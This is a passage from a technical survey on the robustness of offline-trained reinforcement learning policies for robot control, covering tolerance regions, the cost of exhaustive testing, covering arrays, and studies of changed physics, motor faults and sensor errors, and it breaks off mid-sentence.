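$J(\pi;c)$ describes one trained policy, with its parameters fixed. Papers more often make claims about a method, such as CQL or IQL. A method produces a different policy for each dataset $D$, random seed $\omega$ and choice of settings $h$, and each of these policies has its own tolerance region:

$$\pi=\text{Method}(D,\omega,h)$$

The seed alone can matter greatly. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports that domain randomization produced policies whose worst-case scores differed widely between seeds. The dataset matters too, as Qiao and colleagues found when they trained their hopper on less data.

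Fu and colleagues warn against tuning an algorithm's settings in the test simulator, and the warning also applies to changed environments. If an engineer tries twenty values of CQL's penalty weight on a heavier runner and keeps the best, the chosen policy may well tolerate the heavier body, but the result doesn't show that CQL would have produced that policy from the records alone.

Averaging over seeds can hide differences between policies. A mean return of 60 at double mass could come from ten policies that each score 60, or from five that score 120 and five that score 0. With a threshold of 50, all ten policies tolerate the change in the first case, but only five do in the second.

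Checking each context separately can also mislead. Suppose ten policies are tested in ten contexts, and each policy fails in exactly one context, different from the others'. Nine of the ten policies tolerate any given context, but no policy tolerates all ten contexts.

A claim that a method tolerates a set of changes $U$ could take this form:

$$\Pr_{D,\omega}\big[\,U\subseteq T_\tau\big(\text{Method}(D,\omega,h)\big)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

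The claim is that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the policies the method produces tolerate every context in $U$. It has to specify the robot and task, the kind and size of datasets, the set $U$ and the threshold. It also needs a rule for choosing $h$ that someone with only the dataset could follow. If one trained policy fails, the method does not always work, but one success does not establish how often it works.

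A company that plans to install one trained network on a thousand identical robots may need to know only what that network tolerates. If it plans to retrain on new logs every month, it needs to know what policies trained by the same method generally tolerate.

### Region of attraction

A controller's region of attraction, long studied by control engineers, is the set of starting states from which the controller brings a system to its target and keeps it there. It is easy to confuse with the tolerance region, but it is defined for fixed physics. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, the region of attraction might include a 10-degree lean at rest but not the same lean with a fast outward swing.

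A policy can have a large region of attraction but a small tolerance region. For example, a system with position $x$ and control $u$ might follow $\dot{x}=ax+u$, where $\dot{x}$ is the speed at which $x$ changes, and drift away from its target at zero without control. The controller $u=-1.1x$ gives $\dot{x}=(a-1.1)x$. With $a=1$, $x$ moves towards zero from every starting point, so the region of attraction is unlimited. If $a$ rises to 1.2, $x$ moves away from zero from every starting point except zero.

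There is nevertheless an exact connection in simple cases. Suppose the physics and the controller involve no chance, and the return is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure. Let $R_c(\pi)$ be the region of attraction in context $c$, and $d_0$ the starting distribution. Then

$$J(\pi;c)=\Pr_{s_0\sim d_0}\big[s_0\in R_c(\pi)\big].$$

The policy tolerates a context with threshold 0.9 if at least 90% of starts in that context fall inside the policy's region of attraction. A change in physics can shrink or move that region until fewer than 90% of starts fall inside it.

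In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) measured such a loss for a pendulum on a cart. They trained one controller in a detailed simulation of their laboratory equipment and another in a simplified linear model that left out friction and some of the rotational inertia. Each controller learned by trial and error in its own simulation, not from recorded data, and balanced the pendulum there. The controller from the linear model also balanced it in the detailed simulation, although the cart moved slightly past its 0.2-metre limit.

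Xu and Tran then ran each controller five times on the real equipment. The controller from the linear model failed in three runs, once after almost 30 seconds, and shook constantly in the other two. The controller from the detailed model stabilised the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. To compare regions of attraction, they simulated 40-second runs from 80,979 starting states:

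| Trained in | Tested in | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

The first two rows show one policy before and after a change in the physics. The detailed model would lie outside that policy's tolerance region if the task required success from 25% of these starts, but both models would lie inside it if the task required only 15%.

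The smaller region may also explain why the controller did badly on the real equipment, where noise and delays can push the system into states from which it no longer recovers. The cart's friction, which the linear model ignored, is another likely cause, according to Xu and Tran's sensitivity analysis.

Xu and Tran concentrated their sampling around starts that had already succeeded, so the percentages do not measure the share of all possible states. They also compared two trained policies, one from each model, so the comparison does not show how much the results would vary with the random seed.

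## Why the possible changes cannot all be tested

The direct way to map a policy's tolerance region is to run the policy in every context it might meet. According to one argument, nobody can do this, so research should change direction:

1. The possible changes are far too many to test.
2. Researchers have tried only a few kinds.
3. Success under one kind of change does not establish success under another.
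4. Researchers should therefore characterise where a policy works and where it breaks, instead of adding to a list of changes it has survived.

Different papers make different parts of this argument. Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, write that varying the mass and joint damping of two simulated runners covers "only a small subset of possible dynamics changes". Wibowo and colleagues conclude that "strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others". Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, comes closest to making the whole argument, calling exhaustive testing of robot controllers over many parameters "intractable" and proposing to locate the boundary between success and failure instead.

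### Counting the settings

Ball and colleagues tried seven values of HalfCheetah's mass and seven of its damping, from 0.25 to 1.75 times normal, which makes 49 settings. Each further factor with seven values multiplies the number of settings by seven. Even one robot task can involve eight factors. For picking up an object and putting it down, Kim varies friction, the object's mass, size, shape and off-centre weight, the error in the robot's joint positions, the number of obstacles and the object's placement.

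Kim ran 30,000 simulated trials in under 14 hours on one workstation, or about 2,140 an hour. At that rate, one trial per setting would take this long:

| Factors with seven values each | Settings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | under 2 minutes |
| 8 | 5,764,801 | about 112 days |
| 12 | 13,841,287,201 | over 700 years |

A thousand workstations would finish the 12-factor grid in about nine months, but adding four factors would multiply the work by 2,401. A real robot running one trial a minute would need 11 years to finish the eight-factor grid.

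One trial per setting is also too few when chance affects the result. Estimating a success rate of about 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 trials per setting, which would extend the 112 days to about 31 years.

The grid leaves out changes that have no scale. Ball and colleagues also disabled legs of a simulated four-legged robot, and a leg is either disabled or not. If each of a robot's 12 joints can be normal, locked or weakened, there are 531,441 combinations, even with only one level of weakness. Edits to an environment's rules cannot be counted this way.

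The environment can also change during a run, which multiplies the number of possible tests. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps starts in the nominal environment and switches once to one of the other 48 settings of mass and damping. The switch can happen at 999 moments, which gives about 48,000 different runs. With two switches there are about 1.1 billion. Ball and colleagues tried one run with a single switch, in which both mass and damping dropped after 500 steps.

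An engineer can shorten the list by leaving out changes that the deployment rules out, such as loads above the robot's rated limit. This narrows the range of each factor but usually leaves the number of factors unchanged, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of factors.

### How few kinds researchers have tried

Wibowo and colleagues classified the experiments in eleven studies by which of the five mechanisms changed. Seven studies changed the initial states, which in this classification include the layout and appearance of a scene. One of them trained an agent in mazes of 5 by 5 cells and tested it in mazes of 9 by 9. Seven studies changed the dynamics, for example by attaching an extra weight to a real pendulum. One changed the reward. None changed the observation mechanism or the execution of the policy.

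No study changed more than two mechanisms. The five mechanisms and three possible timings (before deployment, during it or both) give fifteen kinds of change. The eleven studies together cover six of them.

The mapping is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Wibowo and colleagues chose the studies to illustrate their scheme and did not search systematically. They add that tests of the two missing mechanisms may exist elsewhere, and Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) list several studies of one of them, disturbed observations, in *Robust Gymnasium*. Part of the gap also comes from labelling, since Wibowo and colleagues count a recoloured background as a changed initial state and not as a changed observation. The mapping is better evidence about individual studies, each of which tested its method on only one or two mechanisms. Gu, Shi and colleagues likewise report that earlier work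 on robustness typically involves one type of disturbance, and that only a few studies combine several.

There is even less evidence for offline learning. The mapping describes only one of the eleven methods as trained offline, and that method kept updating its model of hazards after deployment.

Gu and colleagues built their benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, to widen the range of changes that can be tested. It has more than sixty simulated tasks, including walking, opening doors and handling objects with a robot hand. A user can disturb what the agent observes, the actions it sends or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise or chosen by an adversary. It can also be a change to the robot's body, such as a longer torso, or to its surroundings, such as a second arm that gets in the way. Users can combine disturbances and apply them at any step, though not every task supports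 every type.

The paper's experiments cover a small part of this range. Most disturb one stage of the interaction at a time, and they mainly test online algorithms. Many also apply the disturbance during training, so the algorithm can learn to cope with it, which an offline algorithm cannot do if its records come from a single undisturbed environment. When Gu and colleagues added noise only after training, performance dropped especially quickly as the noise grew.

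Timing may also matter. In their tests on a simulated four-legged robot, false observations did more damage when they came every 100 steps than when they came every 500.

### Whether one success predicts another

RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark, tests policies that act on camera images. Wibowo and colleagues compiled its results for Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. These are the percentage success rates of five methods under the harder version of each change. The rates for the original scene are estimates from published learning curves.

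| Method | Original scene | New colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 10 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

VRL3 does best in the original scene but fails completely when the colours change. PIE-G succeeds almost twice as often as SGQN when the colours change, but less than a third as often when the camera moves. Someone who tested only colour changes would therefore choose PIE-G over SGQN, which would be the wrong choice for a robot whose camera might move.

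However, the five methods ranked in the same order under the new colours and the moving background. Wibowo and colleagues classify the first as a change in the initial states and the second as a change in the dynamics. Success under one change can therefore be good evidence about another, even when the two are classified differently.

Changes with the same label can also affect policies differently. In CARLA, a driving simulator, both the weather and the road layout count as initial states. Of seven methods, SVEA had the highest return (98) under mild changes in weather and lighting, but its return was only 3.3 on new road layouts. DrQ had the lowest return (32) under the mild changes and the highest (16) on the new layouts. Every method lost more than half its return on the new layouts. The benchmark averages don't show which of the smaller differences between methods are due to chance.

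Wibowo and colleagues built a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with ten obstacles and a goal, so that they could change each mechanism separately. They trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on this grid for 250 episodes, then changed one mechanism and continued training for another 150. The table gives average success rates in percent over five runs.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
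| **Last 50 episodes before the change** | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| **150 episodes after the change:** | | | |
| Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 55 | 72 | 59 |
| Agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 44 | 56 | 76 |
| Agent rounds the numbers that decide its action | 87 | 82 | 81 |
| Obstacles start to move | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| Rewards change | 75 | 63 | 68 |

DQN did best and PPO worst with moving obstacles, but the order was reversed with the shifted view. Results varied widely between runs, so several of the smaller differences may be noise.

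These figures also mix tolerance with relearning, because the algorithms kept training after the change. Wibowo and colleagues report an immediate effect, the difference between the last score before the change and the first one after it. But each score is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single new episode can move it by at most 2 percentage points. The experiment shows that the best algorithm for recovering from a change depends on the change, but it cannot show how well a fixed policy, such as one trained offline, would have tolerated it.

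Kim reports a more extreme contrast for a single trained network, GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Kim trained it further on recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks. It then succeeded in 97.65% of trials in LIBERO's own simulator but in none of 68 scenarios in another simulator. Kim attributes the failure to differences in rendering, contact physics, objects and camera placement. These all changed together, so it is unclear which one the network could not tolerate.

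A technical fault is another possibility. Six other model entries also scored zero, even in the scenarios with standard lighting and objects. Kim rules out a faulty set-up because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But a scripted controller presumably needs no camera images, so its success does not rule out a problem with the images the networks received.

### If performance changes smoothly

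There are too many possible changes to test them all, but that may not be necessary. If the set of changes a policy tolerates (its tolerance region) has a simple enough shape, the results of a small number of trials determine the results of the rest.

A few tests could cover a whole range of changes if performance changes gradually with each factor. Suppose the runner's return never changes faster than 40 points per normal body mass. If the seven tested masses are 0.25 body masses apart, every mass in the range is within 0.125 of a tested one, so its return is within 5 points of a measured return. A policy that earns at least 65 at each tested mass therefore earns at least 60 at every mass in between.

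When performance changes smoothly with each factor, the tested values can also be further apart. With three values per factor instead of seven, testing every combination of eight factors takes 6,561 trials, which would run in about three hours on Kim's workstation. Twelve factors would take 531,441 trials and about ten days.

The possible errors add up across factors. If the three tested values of each factor lie 0.75 apart and the return changes as steeply with every factor as it does with mass in the example, the return at an untested setting can differ from that at the nearest tested one by 15 points per factor, or 120 points for eight factors. To keep the total at 5 points, no factor could change the return by more than about 1.7 points per unit. Testers would also have to know beforehand that this limit holds, because trials at the tested values cannot rule out a sudden drop between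 them.

Sudden drops in reward are plausible for machines that have to keep their balance. In the earlier example of a system that drifts away from its target, the controller $u=-1.1x$ succeeds when $a$ is 1.09 and fails when $a$ is 1.11. Similarly, a walking robot that barely recovers from a stumble earns far more reward than one that falls.

Kim's measurements include both gradual and abrupt changes in success rate. For a scripted arm with a two-fingered gripper, the success rate rose steadily with friction, from below 10% at the lowest friction to above 70%. For another arm, with a suction gripper, it was above 80% for objects under 0.6 kg but only 31% for objects between 0.94 and 1.23 kg. Linear interpolation between 80% at 0.5 kg and 28% at 2 kg would give about 59% at 1.1 kg. Most of the drop happened within a few hundred grams, which tests at only 0.5 and 2 kg would not have shown.

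Kim also fitted a smooth formula for the risk of failure to 20,000 trials of the two-fingered arm. When one failed and one successful trial were picked at random, the formula gave the failed one the higher risk 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim attributes much of the shortfall to chance, since trials with identical settings can end differently, and estimates that even a perfect formula would reach only 85% to 90%. The smooth formula therefore captured much, but not all, of what could be predicted about this controller.

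### If only a few factors matter

Perhaps most of the eight or twelve factors make no difference. In Kim's formula, friction had the largest effect, followed by the object's mass and the error in joint positions. Size and placement had smaller effects. The number of obstacles, the object's shape and its off-centre weight had no statistically significant effect. If only the three strongest factors mattered, a grid with seven values for each would have 343 settings, and the workstation would test them all in about ten minutes.

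For this to work, the factors left out must be harmless in combination as well as alone. In a separate analysis, Kim found that the number of obstacles altered the effect of mass. The evidence is weak ($p=0.037$, for one of several combinations in the analysis), but a ranking of single factors can miss this kind of interaction. The formula also assumes that each factor pushes the risk in one direction. If an arm failed with both very small and very large objects, the two effects could partly cancel and make size look unimportant.

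A tester would also need to know which factors matter for the policy being tested. Kim's ranking describes a scripted controller, but a learned policy can depend on anything that its training data happened to hold constant. Colour has no effect on the mechanics of a robot hand, yet new colours reduced VRL3's success rate from 90% to zero. A list of important factors for one policy may therefore omit a factor that causes another policy to fail.

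### If failures need only a few factors together

Software testers also face too many combinations of settings to test them all, and they have a well-developed way of dealing with this. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many conditions had to coincide to trigger recorded software failures, and found that one or two were usually enough. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) reports that in a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of failures, one or two values triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that no one had yet found a failure that needed more than six conditions.

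If no failure needs more than $t$ values together, testers can stop once they have tried every combination of $t$ values. They do not need a separate test for each combination, because one test contains many. A covering array is a list of tests in which, for any $t$ factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. NIST gives an array of five tests that covers all pairs among four two-valued factors, which have 16 settings in full. For the runner it could look like this:

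| Test | Mass | Damping | Motors | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | full strength | firm |
| 2 | normal | double | half strength | slippery |
| 3 | double | normal | half strength | slippery |
| 4 | double | double | full strength | slippery |
| 5 | double | double | half strength | firm |

Any two columns contain all four combinations. Double mass and half-strength motors, for example, occur together in tests 3 and 5.

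The savings grow with the number of factors. With $n$ factors of $v$ values each, the number of tests needed to cover every $t$-way combination grows roughly as $v^t \log n$, whereas the full grid has $v^n$ settings. Kuhn and colleagues cover all three-way combinations of ten two-valued factors in 13 tests instead of 1,024. For 20 factors with five values each, the full grid has about 95 trillion settings, but 444 tests cover every three-way combination and 3,019 cover every four-way one. With 30 factors, covering every four-way combination takes only 3,749 tests.

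This greatly reduces the number of tests in the counting example. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 4,295 tests that covers every combination of values for any four of 12 factors with six values each. Kim's workstation would run them in about two hours. For 163 factors, 13,983 tests are enough, and they would take about six and a half hours.

Testing only pairs of changes would not be enough. Researchers planted faults in 41 versions of a program module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Pairwise tests found 53% of the faults, while tests that covered combinations of up to five values found them all. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing" if no failure involves more factors than the tests combine, but adds that nothing guarantees this.

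The method is easier to apply to policies than to software in one respect, because a tester can judge each result by comparing the return with the threshold, while software testers often struggle to work out the correct output for thousands of tests. But the guarantee carries over only if every failure has a small trigger, meaning a set of at most $t$ factor values that makes the policy fail whatever the other factors are. There are reasons to doubt that every failure in a physical task has such a trigger.

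Small losses from several changes can add up to a failure. Slides from NIST (2019) contrast software testing with traditional experiments. Software passes or fails, and a combination of values changes the path through the program, whereas in traditional experiments combinations raise or lower a continuous result. A policy's return is also continuous. Suppose eight changes each take 6 points off a return of 100, and the policy needs 60 to pass. Any six changes leave 64, which passes, but any seven leave 58, which fails. A test array that covers every six-way combination may not include a test with at least seven of the changes, so it can miss the failure.

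One change can also hide the effect of another. Suppose the runner slips and falls on slippery ground when everything else is normal, but either weaker motors or more joint damping softens its steps enough to prevent this. All three slippery tests in the table include one or the other, so the runner passes all five tests and the failure goes undetected. Only the ground differs from normal, but the failure depends on three values, since it occurs only on slippery ground with full-strength motors and normal joint damping. Tests that change one factor at a time would catch this failure, but not similar ones that occur only when two factors change.

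A policy that fails in 30% of runs in a given setting will pass a single trial 70% of the time and ten in a row about 3% of the time. Settings can also vary continuously. Kuhn and colleagues note that most programs have continuous inputs with huge ranges, so testers must choose which values to include. An array with masses of 1 and 2 contains no test at 1.5, so relying on it requires assuming that behavior changes fairly smoothly between tested values, as well as that failures depend on only a few factors. A tester can add columns for disabled legs or the timing of a change, but only after thinking of them.

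Kim's data offer limited support for the idea that combinations of only a few changes trigger failures. Low friction and a heavy object interacted, reducing success by more than their separate effects would predict. But Kim didn't analyze combinations of three or more factors, so we can't tell from these results how often such combinations matter.

Even a covering array that finds every kind of failure doesn't locate the failure boundary. NIST's *Our Research Program* lists finding the combination responsible for a failed test as a separate research area. If test 5 fails, the cause might be the double mass, the extra damping, the weak motors or some combination of them. An engineer who wants to know whether the runner can carry the load on firm ground with normal joints and motors needs a trial that the array does not contain.

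## Changed physics, faulty motors and faulty sensors

In 2021 Ball and colleagues measured how changes to the body affect an offline-trained policy. They used MOPO, a model-based method, to train policies on recordings of HalfCheetah with its normal body. They then tested the policies at all 49 combinations of mass and joint damping, without training them on the new settings.

With the normal body, the return matched published results. In one corner of the grid it often fell below 1,000, which means the runner barely moved forward, and the largest losses reached 90%. But a policy doesn't always get its highest return in the environment that produced its data. A few settings gave slightly higher returns than the normal one. One was 0.75 times the normal mass with normal damping, probably because a lighter body takes less force to accelerate.

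### Training on altered predictions

Because MOPO trains the policy inside a learned model, the training can include physics that nobody recorded. Ball and colleagues call their version Augmented World Models. It works like this:

1. Learn a model of the normal body from the recordings.
2. For each transition used to train the policy, draw a random vector $z$ with one number between 0.5 and 1.5 per state coordinate. Multiply the change in each coordinate by its number, so that the next state becomes $s + z\odot(s'-s)$. If a joint's speed would have risen from 2.0 to 2.4 and its number is 0.5, the policy sees a rise to 2.2.
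3. Show $z$ to the policy together with the state, so that it can learn to act differently for different $z$.
4. At deployment, estimate $z$. A linear formula, fitted during the run, predicts how the state really changes. Dividing its prediction by the learned model's prediction for the normal body gives the estimate.

The estimate requires no reward signal, so it would also work on a robot that cannot measure its own success. For the first 300 steps, the policy receives a vector of ones, which represents the normal body. After that, the method keeps every number in the estimate between 0.93 and 1.07, a much narrower range than in training.

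The effect of this training depends on which quantity it scales. If a coordinate moves from 10.0 to 10.1, multiplying the next state by 1.1 gives 11.11, so the change grows from 0.1 to 1.11. Multiplying the change by 1.1 gives 10.11, so the change grows only to 0.11. In tests on HalfCheetah, scaling the change worked best. Scaling only the next state helped less, and scaling both states by the same factor made the policies worse than plain MOPO.

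These returns are averages over the whole grid of 49 settings for HalfCheetah and 25 for Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The "mixed" data come from a policy's whole training history up to a set level of performance.

| Training data | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, augmented | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,303 | 2,818 | 569 | 706 |
| Mixed | 3,447 | 3,948 | 946 | 1,317 |
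| Medium | 2,954 | 2,967 | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Medium-expert | 1,590 | 2,885 | 1,062 | 2,521 |

Five of the eight gains are statistically significant. The other three are the two gains on medium data and the Walker2d gain on random data. The averages include the normal body and don't show how many settings passed any given threshold, so the tolerance region may have grown by a few settings or by many.

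Most of the benefit seems to come from the varied training. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, estimating $z$ during the run accounted for about 80 of the total gain of about 500 in average return. The estimate also helped with some, but not all, of the other changes.

| Change | MOPO | Augmented, no estimate | Augmented, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mass and damping | 1,634 | 1,715 | 1,804 |
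| Ant, one crippled leg | 1,370 | 1,572 | 1,680 |
| Ant, two crippled legs | 700 | 697 | 795 |
| HalfCheetah, one larger body part | 4,891 | 5,194 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah, one smaller body part | 5,151 | 5,488 | 5,263 |

For the resized body parts, whose mass and width were 25% above or below normal, using the estimate lowered the score by about 225 points compared with giving the policy the input for unchanged physics. Ball and colleagues suggest that a linear formula may be too simple for these bodies, or that scaling the normal changes cannot reproduce the new physics.

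Scaling can fail to reproduce the effect of a weakened motor. Suppose that in one step a motor raises the body's upward speed by 3 units while gravity lowers it by 2, a net change of +1. At half strength, the motor adds only 1.5, so the net change is −0.5. Multiplying the original +1 by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 cannot produce this change, because the result is always positive.

The estimate was most useful in the run where mass and damping dropped after 500 steps. The MOPO policy kept pushing with the same force, and the lighter runner fell forward. The augmented policy also did worse at first, but once it had a new estimate, it received more reward per step than before the change.

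### Friction, gravity and body shape

Studies of changed dynamics usually build their own test environments, which makes their results hard to compare. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a common benchmark of 122 simulated tasks. It lets methods learn from plentiful experience in the normal environment and a little in the changed one, so it isn't a zero-shot test, and methods that fail do so despite some experience of the change.

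| Robot | What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Four walking or running robots | Friction or gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal |
| The same four | Range of selected joints | 80%, 50% or 20% of normal |
| The same four | Size of legs, feet, thighs or torso | Three levels, such as legs at 80%, 50% or 20% of their length |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Layout of the walls | 18 layouts |
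| Robot hand | Finger length, or range of the thumb and index finger joints | 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of normal |

In the main comparison, six methods trained for a million steps in the normal environment and 100,000 in the changed one. None was best everywhere. PAR, which penalises experience from the normal environment that seems not to match the changed one, did best on the walking robots but failed with the robot hand. No method earned a meaningful return in the mazes. Soft actor-critic, trained on both kinds of experience as if they came from one environment, did well on many of the changes.

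Lyu and colleagues also used fixed D4RL recordings of the normal environment in place of the environment itself. The tasks were one with five times normal gravity and another with half the normal friction. Recordings of expert behavior didn't reliably lead to better policies than recordings of weaker behavior. Even expert recordings of the normal environment may contain little that resembles the changed one.

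A change that looks large may also be easy to handle. Almost every method did quite well when the four-legged robot's ankles had only a fifth of their normal range. Performance in the normal environment was a poor predictor of performance in the changed one. In a friction task, VGDF did well after the change but badly before it, while DARC did the opposite. That comparison covered only two tasks, but it is a reason not to choose a policy for a changed environment by its standard benchmark score.

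### Motors that deliver the wrong torque

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tested policies on robots with faulty motors. Each motor delivers a fixed multiple of the commanded torque throughout a run. The multiple lies between 0.7 and 1.3 for HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant. This is the proportional fault described earlier, with a separate strength $k$ for each motor, except that $k$ can exceed 1.

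The random condition uses new, randomly drawn multiples in every run. In the adversarial condition, an algorithm searches for the combination of multiples that lowers the policy's return most. For HalfCheetah, it starts with 90 random combinations and runs the policy with each. It creates each new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two combinations to the most damaging one so far, then mixing the result with an existing combination. The candidate replaces that existing combination if it lowers the return at least as much. The search stops after 30 rounds.

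The table compares the average returns of three offline methods (BCQ, IQL and TD3+BC, which adds a cloning penalty to TD3) with those of three online methods (PPO, soft actor-critic and TD3). The offline methods learned from expert recordings.

| Robot | Training | Healthy motors | Random faults | Worst faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
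| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Under random faults, the offline policies kept 64% to 72% of their normal return and the online policies kept 67% to 83%, though the offline HalfCheetah policies still had a higher return than the online ones. Under the worst faults, the offline HalfCheetah policies kept 6% of their normal return, compared with 58% for the online ones. On Hopper, both groups kept about 15%.

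Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to learning offline, but their results with other datasets suggest that the choice of dataset matters at least as much. Each table cell gives the average return of the three offline methods, first with healthy motors and then with the worst faults.

| Robot | Expert data | Medium-expert data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 / 376 | 2,289 / 462 | 1,733 / 649 |
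| HalfCheetah | 10,814 / 595 | 9,756 / 1,817 | 5,536 / 3,281 |
| Ant | 4,467 / −1,280 | 4,323 / 1,459 | 3,980 / 1,711 |

(The 462 is the mean of the three methods' published results. The published average, 700, does not match them.)

HalfCheetah policies trained offline on medium data kept 59% of their return, about the same share as the online policies, so learning from a fixed dataset does not by itself make a policy this fragile. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the result to the wider coverage of the medium and medium-expert data. Speed might also explain it, because the medium policies run only half as fast as the expert ones, and a slower gait may be easier to keep stable.

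One result partly separates the two explanations. With TD3+BC, the expert and medium-expert data gave almost the same HalfCheetah return with healthy motors (11,713 and 11,729). Under the worst faults, the return was 1,227 with expert data and 2,273 with medium-expert data, which is still a loss of about four fifths. The speed with healthy motors was nearly the same, so the medium-expert data's coverage probably helped, although that dataset is also twice as large.

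### Why editing the recordings did not help

Ayabe and colleagues also tried adding the faults to the training data by multiplying the actions in the expert recordings by fault factors, while leaving the recorded outcomes unchanged. Random factors made little consistent difference to how well policies withstood the worst faults. Factors from the adversarial search made the policies perform much worse even on healthy robots. The average HalfCheetah return with healthy motors fell from 10,814 to 857.

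This may be because the edit scales commands in the wrong direction. Suppose the expert commanded a torque of 0.5 and the fault leaves the motor with 70% of its strength. To deliver 0.5, the policy must command 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The edited record pairs a command of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with the outcome that 0.5 produced. A policy that copies this record delivers 0.35 with a healthy motor and about 0.25 with the faulty one. The edit therefore makes a healthy robot move as if it were faulty, and applies the fault twice on a faulty robot. This would also explain why these policies did better with random faults than with healthy motors (1,805 against 857 on HalfCheetah), since a random fault sometimes cancels part of the edit.

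Dividing each recorded action by the motor's strength $k$ would give correct records, as long as the new command stays within the motor's limits and the engineer recalculates the penalty for effort.

Adjusting the command to compensate works only for a known fault, since a motor at 70% strength needs a command of 0.71 to produce the same output as a motor at 130% strength given 0.38. Ayabe and colleagues argue that policies need feedback from running on the faulty robot.

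### Practising with faulty motors

A year later, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) provided that feedback in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. They trained a policy offline with TD3+BC on expert recordings, then removed the cloning penalty and continued training online for a million steps. During online training, faults disturbed the actions with a fixed probability of 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. They chose these faults by searching for ones that hurt the offline policy, and the final tests used faults from a new search.

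Scores are on the D4RL scale, where 100 matches an expert. Each cell gives the scores with healthy motors, random faults and the worst faults.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111 / 63 / 14 | 97 / 75 / 12 | 120 / 87 / −21 |
| Online from scratch, adversarial faults | 81 / 77 / 57 | 34 / 31 / 28 | 34 / 32 / 24 |
| Offline, then practice without faults | 89 / 79 / 17 | 93 / 73 / 41 | 128 / 103 / 33 |
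| Offline, then practice with random faults | 103 / 96 / 57 | 94 / 83 / 52 | 134 / 105 / 56 |
| Offline, then practice with adversarial faults | 84 / 89 / 84 | 90 / 74 / 55 | 130 / 100 / 92 |

Practice with adversarial faults raised Ant's worst-fault score from −21 to 92. Robots can evidently still walk well with motor faults of this size, so the failures probably come from the offline policies rather than a physical limit. The policies trained from scratch scored only 34 on healthy HalfCheetah and Ant robots, which suggests they were still learning the basic task.

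Online practice with working motors also raised the worst-fault score, from 12 to 41 on HalfCheetah and from −21 to 33 on Ant, but it barely changed the score on Hopper. This practice exposes a policy to its own mistakes, and some of that experience apparently remains useful when motors are faulty.

Ayabe and colleagues argue that staying close to the data conflicts with tolerating motor faults. TD3+BC penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, so it discourages a command of 0.71 where the records show 0.5. They state formally that if compensating for a fault requires actions further from the recorded behaviour than a method allows, the method can't generally be expected to learn to compensate from the data. But when they kept the cloning penalty during practice, the policies improved more slowly and ended only slightly worse, so the lack of experience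 with faults seems to be a bigger obstacle than the penalty.

Too much training with motor faults can also hurt performance with healthy motors, as it did for Hopper, whose score fell from 111 to 84. To limit such losses, Ayabe and colleagues adjusted the probability of faults during training, raising it when the policy's score improved and lowering it when the score fell. After a million steps, this gave worst-fault scores 4 to 8 points higher than a fixed probability. After three million steps, Hopper scored 97.5 with healthy motors, compared with 76.5 when the probability rose at a constant rate. But Hopper's score had dipped to 75 after two million steps, so the advantage depends on when training stops.

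This takes a million steps of trial and error with faulty motors. A good simulator can provide those steps, but people often choose offline learning because they don't have one.

### Small errors in sensor readings

A policy has to change its commands when a motor is weak, but it should mostly keep them the same when a sensor is slightly wrong, because the true state has not changed. Offline-trained policies don't always keep them the same. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) took a CQL policy for Walker2d and made small changes to its normalised sensor readings, chosen to change the policy's action the most. Even very small errors reduced performance, and the value estimates varied more as the errors grew. Training had fitted the values at recorded states but had not made them change gradually between those states.

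Their method, RORL, adds three terms to training:

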